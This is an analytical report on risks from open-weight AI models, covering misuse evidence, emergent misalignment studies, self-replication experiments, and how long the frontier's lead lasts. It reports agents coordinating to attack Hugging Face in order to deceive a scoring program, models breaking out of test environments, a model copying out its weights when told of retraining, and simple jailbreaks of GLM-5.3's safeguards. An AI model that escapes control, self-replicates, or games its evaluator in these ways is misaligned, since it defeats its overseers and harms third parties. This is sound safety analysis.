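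But terrorists' preference for simple tools is a weak reason to expect them to avoid modified models. A small modified model is free, runs on an ordinary computer and requires no account that a company could ban. As these models become easier to install, the same preference could lead more terrorists to use them.

The other reading is that misuse is common but rarely recognised. A simple estimate of the total number of cases is the number known divided by the fraction that investigators recognise. Five known cases would suggest ten in total if investigators recognised half of them, and 5,000 if they recognised one in a thousand. Nobody has a good estimate of this fraction for models that people run privately.

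The fraction of cases that are recognized differs between crimes, because someone has to notice the harm and then discover that a modified model contributed to it. Everyone would notice an attack that killed 50 people, and police would search the suspects' computers. No attack of that size is widely known to have involved a modified model, which is fairly good evidence that such attacks have been rare or absent.

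Many victims of fraud and extortion never go to the police, who catch only some of the offenders. A convincing fake message also looks much the same whether a person, a closed model or a modified one wrote it. We would therefore expect a short list of known cases whether misuse was rare or widespread.

The record also contains little evidence yet about the newest models, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Criminals need time to adopt a new tool, and arrests and trials can come months or years after the crime. The court cases of late 2026 therefore mostly reflect what people could do with older, weaker models.

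### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Searches of suspects' computers would help most. A model run at home takes up many gigabytes of storage, and the program that runs it may keep a history of conversations. Police could examine a random sample of devices from fraud, hacking and terrorism cases, including cases with no suspicion of AI use, and publish how often they found modified models. If misuse is rare, they would find few such models and little sign that anyone had used them for the crime. Frequent use in cases that no AI company had reported would support the second reading. The count would still miss suspects who rented servers or erased their files.

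Interviews are another way to avoid relying on AI companies' records. Juelich learned about Boko Haram's use of AI by speaking to former members, and researchers could ask convicted fraudsters and hackers which models they used and why. The answers would be imperfect, because people forget, lie or exaggerate, but they could show whether criminals who lost access to a closed service moved to an open-weight model, gave up or opened another account.

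Investigators would also need to record what the model contributed. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes before testing a model: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Recording the same attributes in real cases would allow investigators to compare those cases with the pre-release tests. Even a single case would be a strong warning if someone with no training had used a modified model to complete an attack that previously required experts. An experienced hacker using one to save a few hours would be evidence of use, but not of a new danger.

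Researchers could also look for changes after major releases. If a particular kind of fraud or attack had more victims soon after an open-weight model made it easier, and closed services saw no matching rise in misuse, that would support the second reading. A single increase would prove little, since criminals change their methods for many reasons and closed models improve at the same time, but the same pattern after several releases would be much stronger evidence.

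## Could a small project create an AI that escapes control?

A small project might also lose control of an AI without intending harm. No publicly known case has led to a disaster, so the evidence comes from experiments and a few incidents at leading developers. The answer depends on how careless small projects are, and even more on how capable an escaped system would need to be.

### Why careless operators are a worry

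Research on keeping AI systems under control mostly assumes that the operator wants to do so. This is reasonable for leading developers, which have security teams and a lot to lose, and would probably keep some precautions even in a race with competitors. It is less reasonable for people who build agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) on open-weight models. Nobody makes them test the model or monitor it, and some will do neither.

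In April 2023 an anonymous developer made ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It did no serious damage, but the developer was willing to run it. People who worry about open-weight models conclude that someone will eventually try every use of an AI agent, however reckless. If an escaped system could spread over the internet, one such attempt might endanger people everywhere, including in countries with strict rules.

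The danger from small projects depends more on the ability of the best open-weight models than on the number of careless people. If 10,000 careless projects each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a worldwide disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − (1 − 10^−5)^10,000, or about 10%. But the projects' risks are not independent, because many of them build on the same few models. If none of those models can survive outside its operator's control, 10,000 careless projects are no more dangerous than one, but a single project may be enough to start a disaster once a model can.

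An escape could begin in several ways. An operator could tell an AI to act against people, as ChaosGPT's developer did. A company could damage a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developer and users want) while training it for some other purpose. Or someone could leave an agent running unattended on an ordinary task, and it could exceed its limits to finish. The first route doesn't depend on an accident, and because anyone can cheaply remove a model's refusals, it is limited mainly by what the model can do.

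### Training that damages alignment by accident

The best evidence for accidental damage comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests. Each answer in the data was code with a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told one user that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to another user who was fed up with their husband.

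On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and causing it takes very little computing. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on all 6,000 examples would take about 24 minutes on one H100 and cost $1.10 at the rental price used earlier.

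Not every modification has this effect. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to stop refusing harmful requests, it complied with them but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models became broadly misaligned but usually still refused openly harmful requests. Removing refusals therefore probably did not make the thousands of "uncensored" models on public websites misaligned in this sense. Training on the same insecure code also did not cause broad misalignment when the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the intent implied by the data as well as the content.

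Training on subjects other than programming can also cause the problem. Other researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and reported misalignment rates of up to 40%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports similar results from 168 unrelated prompts, each answered eight times. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the sports model 27.3% and the finance model 34.5%.

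A startup could conceivably do this by accident, for example by training a health assistant on unreliable advice. But these experiments used deliberately bad data, usually written by another AI. In one follow-up study, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared. When the same team trained a model on incorrect answers written by people, it became broadly misaligned but also often incoherent. Data that is bad through ordinary carelessness may therefore be less harmful than the experimental data.

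The effect is also less reliable in open-weight models than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They ran the comparison twice per model, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) became significantly more misaligned both times, while three others did so once. They also point out that the original team picked its eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was 6%, compared with 20% on those eight.

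Stopping training early often prevents misalignment. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier version of the model that had learned at least 90% of the programming task and was not measurably misaligned. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on a model with 32 billion weights, so its success may depend on the model. Early stopping also requires saving several versions and testing each one. A careful startup can do this cheaply, but the worry is about operators who don't test at all.

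These rates are weak evidence about whether a model would try to escape. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models after fine-tuning on 13 data sets, using 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. The eight kinds include deception and hostility towards humans, but not attempts to gain resources or avoid being shut down. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and caution that their tests may not predict practical harm. A model that sometimes recommends violence endangers its users, but to escape and stay free it would have to pursue one aim consistently over many steps, and these experiments did not find that behaviour.

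### Can open-weight models copy themselves?

A system that can copy itself to other people's computers is much harder to stop than one that runs in a single place. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested this in a closed experiment. They told each model to break into a second computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there, along with the program that let it act as an agent. The open-weight models copied themselves. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead.

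| Model | Type | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 47 | 0 |
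| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, so they apply to a small actor who has removed the refusals. Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 while running on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. It was tested in only 48 runs, so its true success rate could be from about 22% to 47%. The upward trend is clearer than any single figure. Between two versions of the 35-billion-weight Qwen model, success rose from zero to 13% with no increase in size.

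Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on one machine with a single instruction. It spread through three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The four machines were on three continents. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

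Even a low success rate could sustain growth, because the number of copies grows if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before someone shuts it down. A copy would need to make more than three attempts at a success rate of 33%, or about 17 at 6%. One replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a security report that Air and colleagues cite. An escaped system would therefore probably have time for enough attempts, if it could find enough suitable machines.

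The experiment did not test the hard part, which is finding suitable targets. The researchers built the target computers themselves, gave each a single easy flaw and no defences, and told the model which one to attack. Each target also had chips powerful enough to run the model. Few computers on the internet have such chips, and most of those that do are presumably better protected. But the researchers did not fine-tune the models for the task or adapt the agent software to them, so someone who did might get better results.

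### Would a copy want to spread, and could it pay its way?

Air and colleagues told the models to spread, so their results show that models can do this, but not whether they would without being told. Evidence on that question is mixed. In an earlier study that they cite, more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them access to a computing cluster and put them under operational pressure. In another study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents about plans to retrain it to obey harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents. UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. Models seem to do this only in particular situations that researchers set up. However, an operator who deliberately sets an AI loose can instruct it to spread.

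An escaped system would also have to keep running. The tests listed in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* include opening a cloud account, passing an identity check, copying weights and deploying copies that can repeat the process. Air and colleagues report that the best models' success rate on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests measure the skills mostly one at a time and partly in simulation.

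Renting hardware for one copy of a model like Qwen3.6-27B would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. An agent might earn that much through online work or fraud, but Air and colleagues did not test whether it could. METR (2024) had expected the need for money to limit rogue agents, but changed its mind after studying the question. It found no "decisive barriers" to such agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. METR was judging what AI agents could eventually do, since no model at the time could carry out the whole process.

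Anthropic's own rules no longer list autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI's no longer make releases depend on it.

### The case that small projects add little

Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026 as guidance on open releases. The framework covers misuse and accidents but leaves loss of control out of its list of risks. The two organisations say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes loss of control worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

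Tse and colleagues still tell developers to suspend the release of a model that crosses a separate red line for loss of control, and they do not argue that open-weight models are safe from it. Z.ai also has a commercial interest in open release. The larger problem is their plan to wait for evidence. Developers cannot see how people use a released model, so much of the evidence may never reach them, and any that did would come too late to recall the weights. Tse and colleagues also say that fine-tuning by outsiders makes models less predictable, which is a reason to expect some additional risk before anyone has measured it.

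Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a different reason to think small projects matter less. A decade ago, some critics of OpenAI's original plan to share its work feared that anyone with an open model could become a leading developer. Alexander finds the present situation less frightening because people can use an open-weight model "but not improve upon it". This claim is too strong for narrow skills, but much closer to the truth for general competence.

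The most detailed accounts of an AI takeover depend on the ability to improve a model. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra describes agents that set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They recruit each new, more capable model and gradually gain control of the company as it hands more of its work to AI. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems. A small project, by contrast, has few chips, no stronger model in training, and no government that relies on it.

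An escaped agent could, however, get a better model without research by downloading the next open-weight release. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. Switching models would suit an agent that gets its aims from written instructions, because it could pass those instructions to the new model. It would be less useful to an agent whose aims came from training, since the new model would not share them. Deliberate release is therefore more worrying than accidental misalignment in this respect.

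### The clearest failures came from leading developers

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden text. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

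Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. The agents had already found a way to work out the hidden texts, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scoring program so that they could deceive it. The assumption was wrong, and the attack gained them nothing.

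Anthropic had the same problem. After the OpenAI incident, it searched its records and found that several Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, starting as early as April. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that one of the models had tried to access money without permission.

These cases give some support to frontier-scale monitoring, since they happened at companies that such monitoring already covers, and an unreleased model led the most serious one. No comparable accident at a small project is publicly known, but that may be partly because leading developers keep detailed records. Hugging Face detected the attack, but only OpenAI's records established which agents had carried it out and why. Anthropic did not notice its own cases for months. If a small project's agents broke into a company,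 the break-in would look like an ordinary hack to the victim, who might never learn whether a person had ordered it.

The OpenAI incident also resembles a careless small project in that OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it gives its customers. In later tests, adding the instructions and software from ordinary ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also concluded that its usual monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. People who run open-weight agents without supervision have neither protection. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon, though it has some interest in presenting the incident as a problem for the whole industry.

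A small project would find the scale harder to reproduce. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let many of them reason at great length. METR found that the agents together reached some goals they could not have reached alone. At Moonshot's prices, running 1,200 agents continuously for five days would cost about $260,000, not counting the text they read or the many agents that never joined in. A startup or a rich criminal group could afford that, but most individuals could not.

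### What an escaped system would need to threaten everyone

Losing control of an AI is easy if the operator makes no effort to control it. An escaped system endangers everyone only if it can also stay on other people's machines while they try to remove it, and then either seize power or cause harm on an enormous scale.

Open-weight models have shown only some of the abilities an AI would need to escape control. They can copy themselves onto undefended computers when someone tells them where to look, and Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly protected networks. The published tests do not show that they can keep control of real machines for weeks while people try to remove them. With current models, an AI that escaped from a small project would most likely resemble an ordinary computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. It could be expensive and hard to clean up but would probably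 not threaten civilisation.

Seizing power would take far more than escaping control. As long as the best models kept working for governments and companies, an escaped AI would probably need to be nearly as capable as those models and to steal or buy large amounts of computing power, so a small project would be a poor starting point.

An escaped AI could kill many people with a biological weapon without running thousands of copies of itself, but it would need people or automated laboratories to do the physical work. A person who wanted to make such a weapon could already provide the labor and materials, and would need only advice from the model. Deliberate misuse will therefore probably become possible before an escaped AI could make a biological weapon by itself. If so, small projects add more to the risk of misuse than to the risk of losing control.

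That judgement would change if an open-weight model could find its own targets on realistic networks, earn enough to pay for its hardware, or survive a determined attempt to remove it. The most worrying result would be a model that could improve itself through AI research using only the computing power it could steal or rent, because a small project would then no longer be limited to the models others had released. Developers could test for all four abilities in closed environments before releasing a model. They should include versions they have fine-tuned for these tasks, since Air and colleagues used only models as released.

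## Does the frontier's lead leave enough time to warn and defend?

People who worry less about small projects reasonably reply that large developers will reach each dangerous ability first. Anyone monitoring those developers would then learn of the ability before small actors could download a model that has it, and defenders would have stronger models than attackers. Frontier-scale monitoring would therefore be worth having even if it never detected a small project. Whether this works depends on how long the lead lasts and what people manage to do in that time.

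### Two ways the lead could help

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, base the argument on the falling cost of training. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. They write a model's performance as

p = f(i)

where i is the money spent on training compute and f is a function that rises over time as chips and algorithms improve. As f rises, any given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Any given budget also buys better performance, so the largest spenders improve too.

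Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. The largest spender reaches that level first. A mid-sized company can afford to reach it later, and eventually an individual can, but by then the largest spender has a better model. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the ability's discovery and its spread to malicious or careless people the "critical period". They want governments to use this period to learn about the danger and build defences.

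Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that people use only models they have trained themselves. But they warn that publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities immediately and irreversibly. The capability lag for a small actor is then the wait until someone releases a comparable open-weight model, rather than the wait until training becomes cheap. Pilz and colleagues also note that some dangerous abilities may first appear in small specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3. Watching the largest developers may give no warning about such models.

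The frontier's lead could help by providing a warning or by giving defenders better tools. A warning is useful mainly before small actors have the same ability, while better tools stay useful for as long as defenders stay ahead.

Scott Alexander relies on both in the Astral Codex Ten post described earlier. Alexander puts the lead at about six months and argues that closed models could use that time to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. Even after that, Alexander expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers. This assumes that the closed models are aligned, which Alexander says nobody yet knows how to ensure.

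Some researchers who work on controlling AI systems make a similar argument about loss of control. They accept that careless people may run misaligned models. But they think the world is still safer if the more powerful developers have aligned or well-controlled models, because those could repel attacks from the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources.

### How long is the lead?

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared the models on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight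 model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the comparisons. If the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the average gap would be six months.

Kimi K2.6 shows how the two rules differ. It scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on its first day. Under the looser rule, it might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both scores.

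UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the release dates of models with similar hacking ability. On 70 short tasks that test individual skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. In its tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

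Two later measurements fall on either side of these figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used general benchmark scores from the company Artificial Analysis and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so the frontier's lead over small actors would be nearly twice as long if Ergo were the best model they could download.

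| Measure | Period or date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | Combined scores on many benchmarks, averaged over every day | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| UK AISI, hacking | July 2026 | Release dates of models with similar results | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, hacking index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months |
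| Raschka, general benchmarks | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and earlier closed models | About 3 months |

### Why the measurements differ

Part of the difference comes from the subject being tested. Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking than on general benchmarks. Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Developers of open-weight models may also tune them more heavily for well-known public tests, which would make the general lag look shorter than it is.

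The lag on any given day also depends on how recently a strong open-weight model came out. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops suddenly. Epoch AI's average includes these waits between releases, but UK AISI's comparison of release dates leaves them out.

*How far behind are open models?* describes two further problems with measuring the lag. The first model to reach a given score has often been a little lucky, and closed models have more chances to be lucky because benchmark operators usually test more of them. It is also unclear which date a lag belongs to. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview on one measure 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. That lag could describe open-weight models in September 2024, when o1-preview appeared, or in January 2025, when R1 did. Defenders need to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's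 best closed model, and nobody can measure that until it happens.

A lag of months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Two of those, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April 2026. But a weaker model may be cheap enough to run many more times. UK AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model.

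The true lead is longer than any of these figures because leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and public indexes don't include those models. But the extra time helps other people only if the developer tells them about the unreleased model or lets them use it.

The evidence suggests that the largest open-weight models trail the frontier by three to seven months. Someone limited to a gaming computer has to wait longer, perhaps a year or two. The lag can also shorten after a model is released, if people find new ways to get more out of its weights.

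### How much time is left over?

The argument can be written as a subtraction:

M = L − R − D

L is the lag between a closed model gaining a dangerous ability and an open-weight model gaining it. R is the time people take to recognise the danger and start work on a response, and D is the time they take to build and deploy defences. M is the time left after subtracting R and D from L. If M is positive, the defences are in place before small actors have the ability. If M is negative, people are exposed for that many months until the defences are in place.

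The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates.

| Case | L (months) | R (months) | D (months) | M (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick response to a new hacking ability | 6 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Slow response to a new hacking ability | 4 | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Physical defences against disease, started after the warning | 6 | 1 | 36 | −31 |
| The same defences, started three years before any model has the ability | 6 | −36 | 36 | +6 |

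With a lag of only a few months, an ordinary delay in any organisation can use up the whole lead. The fourth case has a negative R because the defenders started before a model showed the ability. Biologists and security experts can start this early because they already know roughly what they fear. Defences that take years to build need that early start, since no measured lag is that long.

If a developer keeps a model to itself for two months and tells nobody, L grows by two months. For everyone outside the company, R grows by the same amount, so their margin doesn't change.

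A negative margin means attackers have an advantage for a period, and the harm depends on what they can do in that time. Six months of extra fraud would be costly but bearable, though going that long without protection against an engineered disease might not be.

### Will anyone recognise the danger and act?

Critics of the argument that the frontier's lead gives enough warning doubt that developers would report a serious problem. They point out that companies have become more secretive as commercial pressure has grown. In early 2025, even Anthropic, whose policy was comparatively strict, promised public summaries only for models it had deployed, not for those still in development. Researchers also had not agreed how much evidence of misbehaviour should raise an alarm. When experiments showed models scheming, pretending to be aligned or tampering with their own rewards, experts disagreed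 about how much this mattered, and most senior policymakers hardly reacted.

The record since then is mixed. Laws in California and the EU now require large developers to report serious incidents, which meets part of the objection, but a model can gain a dangerous ability during testing without causing an incident. Anthropic itself announced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, so R was close to zero in that case. But Anthropic took months to notice that its own models had broken into three organisations from test environments. A delay of three months would use up all of the shortest measured lag and almost half of the longest.

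Recognising a danger also achieves little if the dangerous model is released anyway. One developer that keeps releasing weights is enough to give everyone the dangerous capability. Critics therefore think that only worldwide rules would work, and that a lag of less than a year is far too short to negotiate them. Even a ban on releasing weights might fail because weights can leak. In 2023, the weights of a model that Meta had offered only to approved researchers appeared on a public forum within about a week.

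Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 did not stop Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3 about four months later. Z.ai recognised the model's hacking ability but delayed releasing its weights by only two weeks. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' hacking risks applied to certain closed models and reportedly did not yet cover open ones.

Alexander thinks instead that governments resist paying for preparation but react strongly, sometimes too strongly, after a first shock. AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so on this view a small attack should come first and frighten governments into acting. Alexander thinks they will act in time to deal with hacking and probably bioterrorism, but too late to stop a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would try to stay hidden until it was sure of winning.

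Alexander concedes that biological attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so a large attack might become possible before any small one has happened. If attempts happen independently at an average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−rT). At one attempt per year, the chance is 86% if AI takes two years to go from doubling attackers' effectiveness to multiplying it a thousandfold, but 39% if it takes six months. Alexander argues that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking would get governments' attention in any case.

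The larger difficulty is that a government can stop future releases but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Waiting for a shock before acting is reasonable only if the models in circulation by then cannot do much worse than the shock itself. That is a risky assumption when models are improving as fast as they did in 2026.

### Have defences arrived in time?

Hacking is the best test so far, because a closed model served as a public warning before an open-weight model with similar abilities appeared. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it widely. The defenders found more than 10,000 security flaws in critical software. By late September, five months after Anthropic's announcement,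 Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. Simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger of open-weight models. Epoch AI's longer estimate for GLM-5.3, six to seven months, also suggests GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but not as well. Even so, defenders had at most about five months before a comparable model was public.

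The frontier's lead leaves little time to defend. AI can find flaws quickly, but people still have to confirm each one, write a repair and check that the repair breaks nothing else.

Users are still at risk after a fix is published, because attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw, then attack people who have not yet updated. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this to all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from someone who only opened a web page. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

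Their experiment also shows some of the obstacles attackers face. Each attack cost about $1,000, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including setting up a realistic test environment. Spending about the same amount on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

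A programme like Glasswing can therefore create new openings for attackers while it closes old ones, because every published repair helps them find the flaw it fixes. Ament and colleagues propose keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship and then delivering them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but a model that needs 12 hours to develop an attack can finish well within that time.

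Events in October 2026 suggest that defenders were strained but not overwhelmed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that people called "Black October". Lambert sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs, but expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

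For Firefox at least, the lag was too short for defences to be ready, and M was negative. The damage was limited enough that society could keep repairing software while under attack. Frontier-scale monitoring still had some value, because defenders would have found fewer flaws without any warning.

### Is attack easier than defence?

A stronger model helps a defender only if defence is feasible. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They are describing different parts of the problem, since copying a defence costs almost nothing once it exists, but each organisation still has to install it.

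Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is more pessimistic about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Byrnes argues that well-behaved AGIs could often fail to stop badly behaved ones, because attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust their own AGI enough to let it act, and defenders may lack the resources. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination and a more resilient society would solve these problems.

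The options that Byrnes thinks might work are all extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI, set up a huge defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe, or rely on a friendly AGI that does not submit to human correction. The last option presents a dilemma for anyone who hopes aligned AI will defend them, because an AI that always waits for permission may be too slow or too restricted to win, but letting it act without permission creates one of the dangers they wanted protection from.

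*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines one restriction on defenders, the law, in detail. If an escaped AI is running on thousands of hacked computers in several countries, a security company can protect its own customers but may not break into other people's machines to delete the copies. A police force can act only after a crime and within its own borders, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. The escaped AI has none of these limits. But defenders have lawful access to money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of governments, which an escaped AI would have to steal or fake.

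The same essay explains why adding defences helps in some cases and not in others. If attacks have to get through four independent layers that each stop 70% of attempts, only about 0.8% (0.3^4) succeed. But an attacker may be able to choose between separate routes to disaster, such as hacking, biological weapons and manipulating people. With five independent routes and a 95% chance of holding each, the chance of holding all five is only about 77% (0.95^5). One badly defended route can undo good work on all the others. The essay concludes that the overall balance is uncertain.

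One participant in the discussion of *Six thoughts on AI safety*, a LessWrong essay, questions why anyone should treat the attacker's advantage as infinite. If it takes k dollars of defence to counter each dollar of attack, defenders can still win by spending more than k times as much. Leading developers could run millions of copies of their models, while a small project might afford a thousand. With a thousand times as many copies, defenders would lose only if it took more than a thousand dollars of defence to counter each dollar of attack. Pilz and colleagues add that greater numbers can protect people even when the defenders' model is no better than the attackers'.

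This reply is fairly convincing for contests that depend on continuous effort, such as searching for software flaws or hunting for copies of an escaped AI. It gives some reason to think that frontier models could contain a weaker AI that escaped from a small project, if the frontier models were aligned and their owners let them act. It is much less convincing for biological weapons. A person who needs only instructions and some help with laboratory mistakes uses very little computing, so the defenders' extra chips don't make that help harder to get. Pilz and colleagues also warn that an excellent protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

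Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a forecast with one ending in which AI wipes out humanity. Buterin objects that such scenarios give the attacker futuristic technology but leave defenders with today's slow institutions. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could surely put sensors, germicidal lamps and air filters in buildings by then. A few years later, it might be able to adapt people's immune systems to each new disease.

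The comparison holds if AI has already made construction extremely fast. But the danger from small actors could come sooner, when a model can advise someone on making a weapon while people still have to manufacture and install every air filter. Physical defences would then take years, as in the third row of the table of margins, and the lead would be too short unless people had started work before any warning from the frontier.

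## Could monitoring reach down to small projects?

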